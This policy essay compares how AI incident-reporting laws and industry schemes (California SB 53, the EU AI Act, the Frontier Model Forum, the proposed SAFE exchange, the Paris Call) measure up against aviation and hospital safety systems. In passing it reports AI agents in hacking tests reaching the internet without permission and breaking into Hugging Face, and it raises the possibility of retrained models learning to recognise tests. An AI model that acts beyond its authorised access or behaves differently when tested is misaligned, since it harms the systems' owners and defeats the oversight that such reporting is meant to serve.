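| Law | Must the developer make a change? | Can an authority order one? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not directly | Not under the reporting provisions |
| New York RAISE Act | Not directly | Not under the reporting provisions |
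| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, the provider must take corrective action | Yes, national authorities can order corrective action or a recall |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | It must report possible corrective measures | Yes, the Commission can require safeguards or a recall |

SB 53 indirectly regulates how large developers respond to critical safety incidents. They must publish a framework that covers their response, and the state can fine them for not following it. But each developer writes its own framework, so a developer can promise a careful review without committing to any particular repair. The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI also seeks changes, but under other laws.

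The Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

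An Article 93 measure is closer to an airworthiness directive than anything in the American laws. But a directive covers every aircraft of the affected type, whichever airline operates it, while an Article 93 measure is addressed to a provider. If five companies had trained their models in the same faulty way, the Commission would have to deal with each of them separately.

GovAI recommends that laws require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and that someone check whether they made the fixes. It also wants the rules to ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry. These are sensible additions, although a regulator could check a repair much more easily than it could check whether other companies had learned from the failure. For example, it is easier to ask whether a company disconnected a test environment from the internet than to establish whether four competitors understand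 why they should check theirs.

### Lessons from a handful of companies

ASRS can publish a pilot's account without identifying the pilot because thousands of others could have written it. There are too few frontier developers for this to work with AI incidents. If a report described hundreds of agents organising an attack through a message board, readers would know it was about OpenAI even if its name were removed.

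Aggregating the reports doesn't solve this. If California received two reports in a year, it could publish that total without identifying anyone, but other developers would learn nothing from it. If it added that one incident involved a new training method, a competitor might guess whose incident it was.

A lesson can be published without the details of the incident behind it. For example, every developer could use a notice advising them to check whether agents in hacking tests can see one another's messages, even if it left out which company discovered the problem and when. This would work less well for a finding about training, because a specific warning could reveal a method the company had spent a lot of money developing.

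A full description of how agents escaped could help an attacker or another agent do the same. Security researchers usually handle this risk by telling the software's maker first and publishing after the maker has had time to fix the flaw. The same approach would suit many AI incidents, and would give Cal OES a reason to delay some details but not to withhold them permanently.

Accascina proposes that lessons should be public by default, with narrow exceptions that are documented, reviewed and time-limited. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not decide alone what to withhold. A company can easily confuse danger to the public with damage to its own reputation.

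### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share certain information about their models' risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

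The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include hacking and acting autonomously, so members could probably have used the channel to discuss the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or monitoring.

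Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that get around safeguards, and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not say how many warnings they shared or what they changed, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the sharing works.

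The events of summer 2026 suggest that this channel does not always work. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting online without permission since May, but Anthropic searched its test logs only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI did not share the earlier warnings through the Forum, or it did and Anthropic did not search its logs in response. The agreement is voluntary, so OpenAI had no duty to tell its competitors.

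The Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does. It worries, among other things, that companies would share less if telling a competitor could trigger a duty to tell the government. That concern is reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by making the duty depend on the event, whether or not the developer has discussed it with anyone. But the Forum's members are the companies that broader duties would bind. Under voluntary sharing, they decide what to share about near misses, and the public can't check their decisions.

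### The SAFE proposal

SAFE, the exchange Accascina was writing about, would take reports from a much wider group. The Open Secure AI Alliance, made up of technology companies and other organisations, proposed it on 4 August 2026, a week after the alliance formed. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of how an industry can learn from confidential reports. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal.

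Members would have to report three kinds of event, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. An operator would have to report even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, which would rule out an argument that Anthropic or OpenAI might otherwise have made about their tests. Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, the record of its actions and the credentials it used.

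| Deadline in the SAFE draft | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send a confidential first report to SAFE |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft. If the other periods had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the first report would have been due on 24 July, the preliminary report on 19 August and the update on repairs on 18 October. OpenAI published its technical report only a week after the preliminary report would have been due. SAFE's main addition would have been the update on repairs, which California does not require and which resembles the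 last stage of the learning loop.

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend fixes. It might also publish tests and rules for detecting a problem, which other companies could run on their own systems. These would suit software better than a newsletter, since an engineer could use a test the day it was published. But SAFE concentrates on security, so it would probably not cover GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research.

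SAFE also lacks features that make ASRS work. Members who report get no protection from enforcement or lawsuits. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that companies want to share and that there had been very little pushback, but they may be less willing the first time they have to report their own mistake.

The draft also lacks a public host. Accascina objects that it has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, and that it admits governments only as observers without control. He also wants international bodies such as the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, to help define the categories and distribute the lessons. The Linux Foundation replies in effect that SAFE would operate neutrally, with no single company in control. That would prevent Nvidia from running SAFE alone, but it would not reassure someone who distrusts the whole industry.

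The more immediate weakness is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance by early August, when it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Victims such as Hugging Face, which is a member, could still report incidents involving those companies' models to SAFE, but it would not receive reports of events that only the developer could see.

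In early September, SAFE was still a request for comments on the alliance's website (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three absent companies were meanwhile planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, explains that this body would write rules for how developers report safety incidents. If both plans go ahead, the companies that build the most capable models could end up reporting to a different place from many of the companies that use them.

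### The Paris Call

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising among other things to share alerts about serious incidents. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

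The Call could connect people whom the Forum leaves out, since it includes governments and one of the victims of the summer's intrusions. But it sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A modest but useful next step would be to list contacts at each signatory and agree on a time limit for alerts.

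### Sharing between rivals

Airlines compete over fares and routes but share safety data, partly because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. AI developers have a similar common interest, since a disaster at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. But they have more to lose by sharing, because explaining a model's behaviour may reveal how a company trains its most valuable product, while an airline's report of a confusing landing approach reveals little about how it makes money.

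Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, adds to their caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Three days earlier, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) had reported on the companies' joint work on safety.

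The lawsuit alleges an agreement to slow down, which is quite different from one company telling another that its test environment leaked. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and much incident information is similar. The Forum also designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law. So the suit is a poor reason to withhold a warning, although a cautious lawyer might still advise delay.

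The antitrust risk grows when competitors agree on what to do about a warning. If the leading developers jointly decided to abandon a training method or postpone their next models, customers could argue that the developers had agreed to compete less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

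A public body could avoid much of this difficulty by collecting the reports and issuing its own recommendations. Each developer would decide separately whether to follow them, as manufacturers do with NTSB recommendations. The body could also publish the developers' replies, which would put some pressure on any company that refused, without requiring any agreement between rivals.

### Changing every copy at once

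AI developers have a major advantage over aircraft manufacturers when people use a model through the developer's servers, because the developer can replace the model for everyone at once. Airlines, by contrast, had six years to install the 737's new rudder system. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, that it can quickly return to an earlier model worldwide or restrict what a model can do, for example by removing its access to tools. In 2025 it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model flatter users.

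The same speed lets a bad update reach everyone before anyone notices the fault. Going back to an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't have the same fault. If the fault comes from a training method the company has used for years, the company may have to retrain the model and then check whether the new version behaves better or has only learned to recognise tests. Developers can distribute a fix in hours but may need months to know whether it works. The fix also reaches only that company's users, and competitors' models stay as they were until somebody warns their developers.

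Downloadable models lack the advantage. Once people have copied a model's weights to their own computers, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make them install it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it can return a model to a previous version worldwide within 12 hours. That can work for the models it runs itself, but not for copies that others have downloaded.

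The developer of a downloadable model may not hear about an incident involving it. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover everyone involved in putting a model to use, as well as the company that trained it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released a similar worm, the model's developer could not switch it off.

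Manufacturers also lose control of aircraft once airlines have bought them, but the FAA knows who owns each one and can forbid the owner to fly it. No register lists everyone who has downloaded a model. A warning would have to go to cloud companies, makers of agent software and platforms such as Hugging Face, which could remove a faulty version or attach a notice to it. They could reach many users, but not someone running an old copy on a private computer.

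## What the loop achieved in aviation, and what happened when medicine copied it

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from reporting and investigation. Medicine provides a second test because hospitals began copying aviation's reporting systems around 2000, though mostly without the investigators and regulators who act on aviation's reports.

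### How much safer flying became

The Flight Safety Foundation gives these worldwide figures, from a 2024 study of deaths in accidents and deliberate attacks on scheduled flights:

| Period | A passenger's risk of dying | Change from the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | Down 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | Down 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | Down 52% |
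| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | Down 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | Down 42% |

Werfelman (2024) notes that the risk fell by about half every ten years, and such a steady decline makes it hard to credit any one programme. ASRS opened in 1976 and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) formed in 1997, but the decline doesn't clearly change pace at either date. The largest fall came in 2008–2017, when many of CAST's measures were in use, but CAST works mainly on American aviation and these figures cover the whole world.

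American airlines improved at least as much. Their fatal accident rate fell 80%, from 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983–2000 to 0.006 in 2001–2017, according to NTSB figures published by the Flight Safety Foundation.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits CAST's work with an even larger fall, of 83%, in the fatality risk of US commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. According to the GAO, two national commissions had asked in 1997 for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. The industry roughly met that target, though the 83% figure is for fatality risk rather than the accident rate. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, makes the claim more carefully, crediting CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

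Fatality risk counts each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008, so the 83% cannot be a simple comparison of deaths in those two years. Annual deaths vary widely, from one in 1980 to 526 in 1985, so any trend depends on averaging over several years.

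Serious airline accidents are few, even over long periods. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents in 23 years that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. The deaths were equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads. At that average rate, the airliner lost near Reagan airport in January 2025 equals about 20 months of risk.

### Other explanations

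Aircraft and training improved over the same decades. Engines became more reliable, and simulators let crews practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Stronger seats and fire-resistant cabins may also have saved people in crashes. Of 1,036 accidents to large Western-built airliners in 1968–2007 examined in a study for the FAA, 672 were survivable.

The loop's strongest claim to success is the terrain warning system, which seems to have removed most of the danger of accidents like TWA 514, in which an aircraft flies into the ground under its crew's control. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that this had never happened to an aircraft with a working terrain warning system. The record ended in 2012, when a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit a mountain after the captain switched off the warnings, believing them to be false.

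However, accident investigation helped to put these devices in cockpits. The FAA required ground proximity warnings on airliners after the TWA crash, and Congress ordered airlines to install collision avoidance systems after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Engineers had to invent the equipment, and the accidents gave the government a reason to require it, so their contributions to the safety gain are hard to separate.

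### What could separate the causes

The cleanest test would be to introduce a reporting programme at different airlines at different times, in random order. Researchers could then compare airlines that already had the programme with those still waiting. If the order weren't random, the most safety-conscious airlines would probably join early and make the programme look better than it was.

Fatal accidents are too rare for such a test. Suppose researchers had split American airlines into two equal groups and given the programme to only one. At the 2001–2017 rate of 23 fatal accidents in 17 years, the group without it would average about seven in a decade. If the programme had the huge effect of preventing half of all fatal accidents, the other group would average between three and four. There would still be about an 18% chance that the group with the programme had at least as many fatal accidents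 as the group without it.

Researchers would therefore have to measure something more common, such as terrain warnings or unsafe landing approaches. They would need to count these events from flight recorder data, because the programme itself would increase the number of reports. The test would still underestimate the benefit if lessons spread, as intended, to airlines still waiting to join.

A single fix is easier to test. If an airport redesigns a confusing approach, analysts can check whether crews make fewer mistakes there than at similar airports that have not changed theirs. Many such tests would show that reports lead to useful changes, but not how much of the 83% is due to reports.

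NASA's own accounts of ASRS are more modest than those of its admirers. *The Development of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (William Reynard, Charles Billings and colleagues, 1986) describes it as a way to find weaknesses in the aviation system and supply data for research on human error. Billings, a physician who led the design of ASRS, wrote about its lessons for medicine in 1998. He considered it a success but warned against expecting fixes simply from collecting reports. When ASRS opened, aviation had already spent decades investigating accidents and studying human error.

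### The collision near Reagan airport

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that aeroplanes and helicopters came within a nautical mile of each other 15,214 times near Washington's Reagan National airport from October 2021 to December 2024, before the collision there in January 2025. In 85 of those encounters, the two aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

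The larger number is less alarming than it looks because the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights in that period. The data also do not show how often the pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep their own distance, which the rules allowed. The airport looked better than average on another common measure, as pilots there received automated collision avoidance instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. Reagan would have ranked 114th of 257 airports by that rate.

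A map of the routes made the danger easier to see. Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter over the river's eastern shore, at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on runway 33. On the stretch that included the collision site, 49% of helicopter flights in one 13-month sample exceeded the height limit at some point.

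Pilots had reported the problem too. The ASRS database held 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024. Some concerned runway 33, and one pilot described changing course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. The number filed may be higher, since most reports to ASRS never enter the database.

An automated system that the FAA designed with MITRE flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly looked for broken rules, so an encounter in which everyone had followed a dangerous procedure could pass as normal.

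But the FAA's own controllers had found the hazard without any of this analysis. A working group at the airport's tower had identified the area where the aircraft later collided as a hotspot, and proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, resisted. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce any record of one.

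Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The Army, whose helicopter was involved in the collision, told the NTSB that this information would have been valuable, but there was no process for sending it.

Analysis failed because nobody routinely added up the close encounters. The feedback failure was worse, because controllers who understood the danger had proposed a remedy and the FAA did not adopt it. After the crash, the FAA took about six weeks to remove that part of the route from its charts. Part of the difficulty is that the FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, so the controllers were asking their own employer to admit that its route was unsafe. The NTSB has now recommended a fixed definition of a close encounter, a public database of them,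 and prompt notice to everyone involved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The feedback stage can fail even when a regulator acts quickly. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made flight control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On 10 March 2019, the same software was involved in the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

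The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault and survived by switching off the motor that moves the tail. Their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention switching off the motor or the continuous stall warning they had flown with. Indonesia's investigators found that these omissions deprived the mechanics and the next crew of important information.

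Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise and stop the fault. But the software stayed the same, so safety depended on pilots diagnosing the fault while several alarms sounded. That November, an American captain complained to ASRS that the manual did not adequately explain the aircraft's systems.

In December the FAA estimated that the design, if Boeing never corrected it, might cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the tail motor, but they were flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it.

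The FAA knew of a plausible cause, had a numerical estimate of the danger and had the power to ground the fleet. The failures were in choosing a temporary fix and in checking whether it would work. The NTSB later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly to such a fault, but had not tested them in a simulator with all the alarms it sets off. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after many other countries had done so.

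### Medicine adopts incident reporting

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The report called for mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm, and for voluntary, legally protected reporting of less serious events. It also set a goal of halving errors within five years.

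England went further by building a single national system, the National Reporting and Learning System, which opened in 2003 to collect incident reports from the whole National Health Service (NHS). By the mid-2010s it was receiving about 1.7 million reports a year, around 13 times as many as ASRS receives now. Roughly a fifth were about patients falling, according to *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015).

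Even this many reports missed most of what went wrong. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari et al., 2007) compared one English hospital's reports with the medical records of 1,006 admissions. It found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported only 54 (17%). An incident had harmed the patient in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system had picked up six of these.

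Doctors are particularly reluctant to report incidents. *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents* (Stewart, Harrison and Lawton, 2013) gives fear of punishment and a lack of confidence in reporting as possible reasons. A nurse whose reports repeatedly go unanswered might reasonably lose confidence too.

The reports also take a lot of time. An American physician writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine estimated that filing, reading and acting on them cost his hospital $1.6 million a year. He put the national cost at $2.4 billion for 30 million reports, or $80 each, and thought most of this work yielded little useful insight. ASRS's processing contract costs less than $25 a report, though that figure leaves out the time pilots spend writing the reports and other people spend fixing the problems.

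### Whether patients became safer

Researchers have had trouble finding a benefit. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) reviewed patient records from 2002 to 2007 at ten North Carolina hospitals. It found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant improvement over that period, even though the state had been unusually active in patient safety.

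Later results are better. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010-2019* (Eldridge et al., 2022) found that harmful events became substantially less common among American hospital patients who had heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. Among heart attack patients, the rate fell from 218 to 139 events per 1,000 discharges. But hospitals were also working on infections, drug errors and other specific problems during that decade, and the study was not designed to measure what reporting contributed.

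In a review, Sehgal calls the impact of health reporting systems mixed. That seems fair, but it is weak evidence for either side because a hospital that encourages reporting may also have better managers and more nurses. Aviation has the same problem of rival causes, but harm in hospitals, unlike in aviation, is common enough to measure in a controlled trial.

### Macrae's critique

Macrae, a psychologist who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, thinks health care copied the wrong part of aviation. Airlines had investigated serious incidents for decades before they built large reporting systems, so reports went to people who already knew how to investigate their causes. Hospitals built online forms, categories and databases without that experience, and in Macrae's words "we collect too much and do too little".

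Macrae argues that in aviation a report is a prompt to investigate. It can be short and partly wrong, because investigators will establish the facts. Hospitals tend to treat reports as data, so they ask for more detail, count the reports in each category and celebrate when the total rises. A rising total may show that staff are willing to speak up, but if they keep reporting the same event, it also shows that nobody has fixed the problem.

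He also objects to who receives the reports. Hospital staff often report to their own managers, who may have contributed to the problem or may use the report to discipline them. At airlines, reports usually go to a safety team that is independent of daily operations and answers to the board. In *Incident reporting and patient safety*, Vincent (2007) similarly treats hospital reporting as one part of a wider safety strategy.

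Macrae's account somewhat flatters aviation. People in aviation had collected the Reagan airport records for years without using them, which is what he criticises hospitals for doing. He had also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national health investigator, so his advice to investigate more matched his own work. But Billings had given much the same warning in 1998, before England built its system, and nothing in the Reagan case contradicts it.

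A rival explanation is that medicine is harder to fix. All aircraft of one type share a design, so a regulator can order the same change to all of them. Patients arrive already ill and differ from one another, and two hospitals may do the same operation with different staff and equipment. A regulator's order also can't stop a frail patient from getting out of bed at night and falling.

Anaesthesia suggests that this explanation is incomplete. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied the insurance claims that followed serious injuries, found that poor monitoring of breathing was a common factor, and adopted standards requiring better monitoring. *To Err Is Human* reported that deaths had fallen from about one in 5,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000 or fewer. Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and put the rate at about one in 13,000. New drugs and equipment also helped, so nobody knows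 how much the study of claims contributed. Still, it led to a specific change that the whole profession could adopt, and most hospital reports do not lead to changes of that kind.

### What the defenders point to

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, comes from researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practices and other primary care. They accept that hospitals and clinics should not simply aim for more reports. But they argue that reports from particular professions or kinds of care could fill gaps, and that reading the free text carefully can reveal causes that counting reports would miss.

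Others think the main value is local. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises an article that accepts that reporting systems are overwhelmed and produce weak recommendations, and suggests concentrating on how each hospital or clinic learns from its own incidents. A ward team that discusses two look-alike drugs can move one to another shelf that afternoon. Such a change would never appear in national statistics, so the lack of a measured national benefit leaves open whether local learning works.

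A national system is more useful for rare hazards that no single hospital would see often enough to recognise. Macrae himself cites a 2008 National Patient Safety Agency alert about hydrogen peroxide in the water supplied to kidney dialysis machines. Hospitals use the chemical to disinfect their pipes, but it can damage the blood of dialysis patients. After the alert, dialysis units everywhere could check their own water. This is much like how an ASRS alert works.

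Macrae's other example is the death of Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, in 2005. She died after her doctors could not get a breathing tube into her throat during a routine operation. Her husband Martin, an airline pilot, assumed that an independent investigation would follow. When he discovered that it normally would not, he persuaded the hospital to commission one. It found that the doctors had lost track of time as they kept trying to insert the tube, although nurses had realised that she needed an emergency airway. He made the findings public, and teachers of anaesthesia have used the case ever since. Doctors may have learned more from this one thorough investigation than from thousands of brief reports about similar difficulties.

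### England's health investigator

England then tried to copy the part that Macrae considered missing. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in 2017 without legal powers of its own. In October 2023 it became the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which can require people and organisations to cooperate and can protect what they tell it, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*. Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* describes HSSIB as modelled on the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

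The law allows some exceptions, but otherwise HSSIB may not share the evidence it gathers with anyone outside the organisation, and regulators and courts cannot use it in proceedings. A nurse can therefore admit a mistake to investigators without giving her employer evidence to dismiss her. This protection is stronger than the NTSB's, which does not cover interview transcripts or factual reports.

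Legally protecting evidence did not ensure that hospitals changed. A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash concluded in July 2025 that safety investigations across the health system had produced many recommendations but no tangible improvements. It advised moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (May 2026) argued that recommendations would carry more weight if they came from the regulator, and promised to keep the legal protection for evidence.

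Opponents doubted that staff would trust the promise. Patient safety managers feared conflicts of interest and less candour if the investigators worked for a body that also enforces the rules, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Macrae raised similar concerns. The same objection had led the FAA to hand its reporting programme to NASA in 1975.

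The government dropped the plan in October 2026, and the Department of Health and Social Care says that HSSIB will keep its current legal status. The bill was still in the House of Lords on 17 November, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). Keeping HSSIB independent does not resolve Dash's complaint. Recipients of its recommendations must reply to them, but replying takes less effort than making changes.

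### Where the loop worked

| Case | Did somebody study the hazard closely? | Did somebody with the power to change things act? | Did anyone check the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 rudder | Yes, the NTSB | Yes, the FAA ordered a new valve and later a new system | Yes, the NTSB said the first fix was not enough |
| Reagan airport | Yes, controllers at the tower | Not until after the collision | There was no fix to check |
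| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, investigators and the FAA | Yes, but with a weak temporary fix | Not adequately before the second crash |
| Dialysis water | Yes, the National Patient Safety Agency | It warned the hospitals, which could test their water | Each hospital had to check its own |
| Most English hospital reports | No | Sometimes, within one hospital | Rarely |

How much an industry learns from incidents depends very little on how many reports it collects. The Eastwind near miss helped the 737 rudder investigation more than a thousand short reports could have. Reagan airport had 15,214 recorded encounters and English hospitals had millions of reports, but that volume did not ensure that anyone learned from them.

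In the successful cases, someone had the time and expertise to study one hazard until they could name a specific remedy. The remedy then reached an organisation that could apply it to every aircraft or dialysis unit concerned. Most hospital reports were never studied that closely. The Reagan controllers did study the hazard and propose a remedy, but they had no outside body to insist that the FAA respond until after 67 people had died.

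The MAX case also shows that even a regulator with full powers can require too little. In the rudder case, the NTSB was still pressing for a better repair two years after the FAA ordered the first one, whereas the MAX investigators had less than five months before the second crash.
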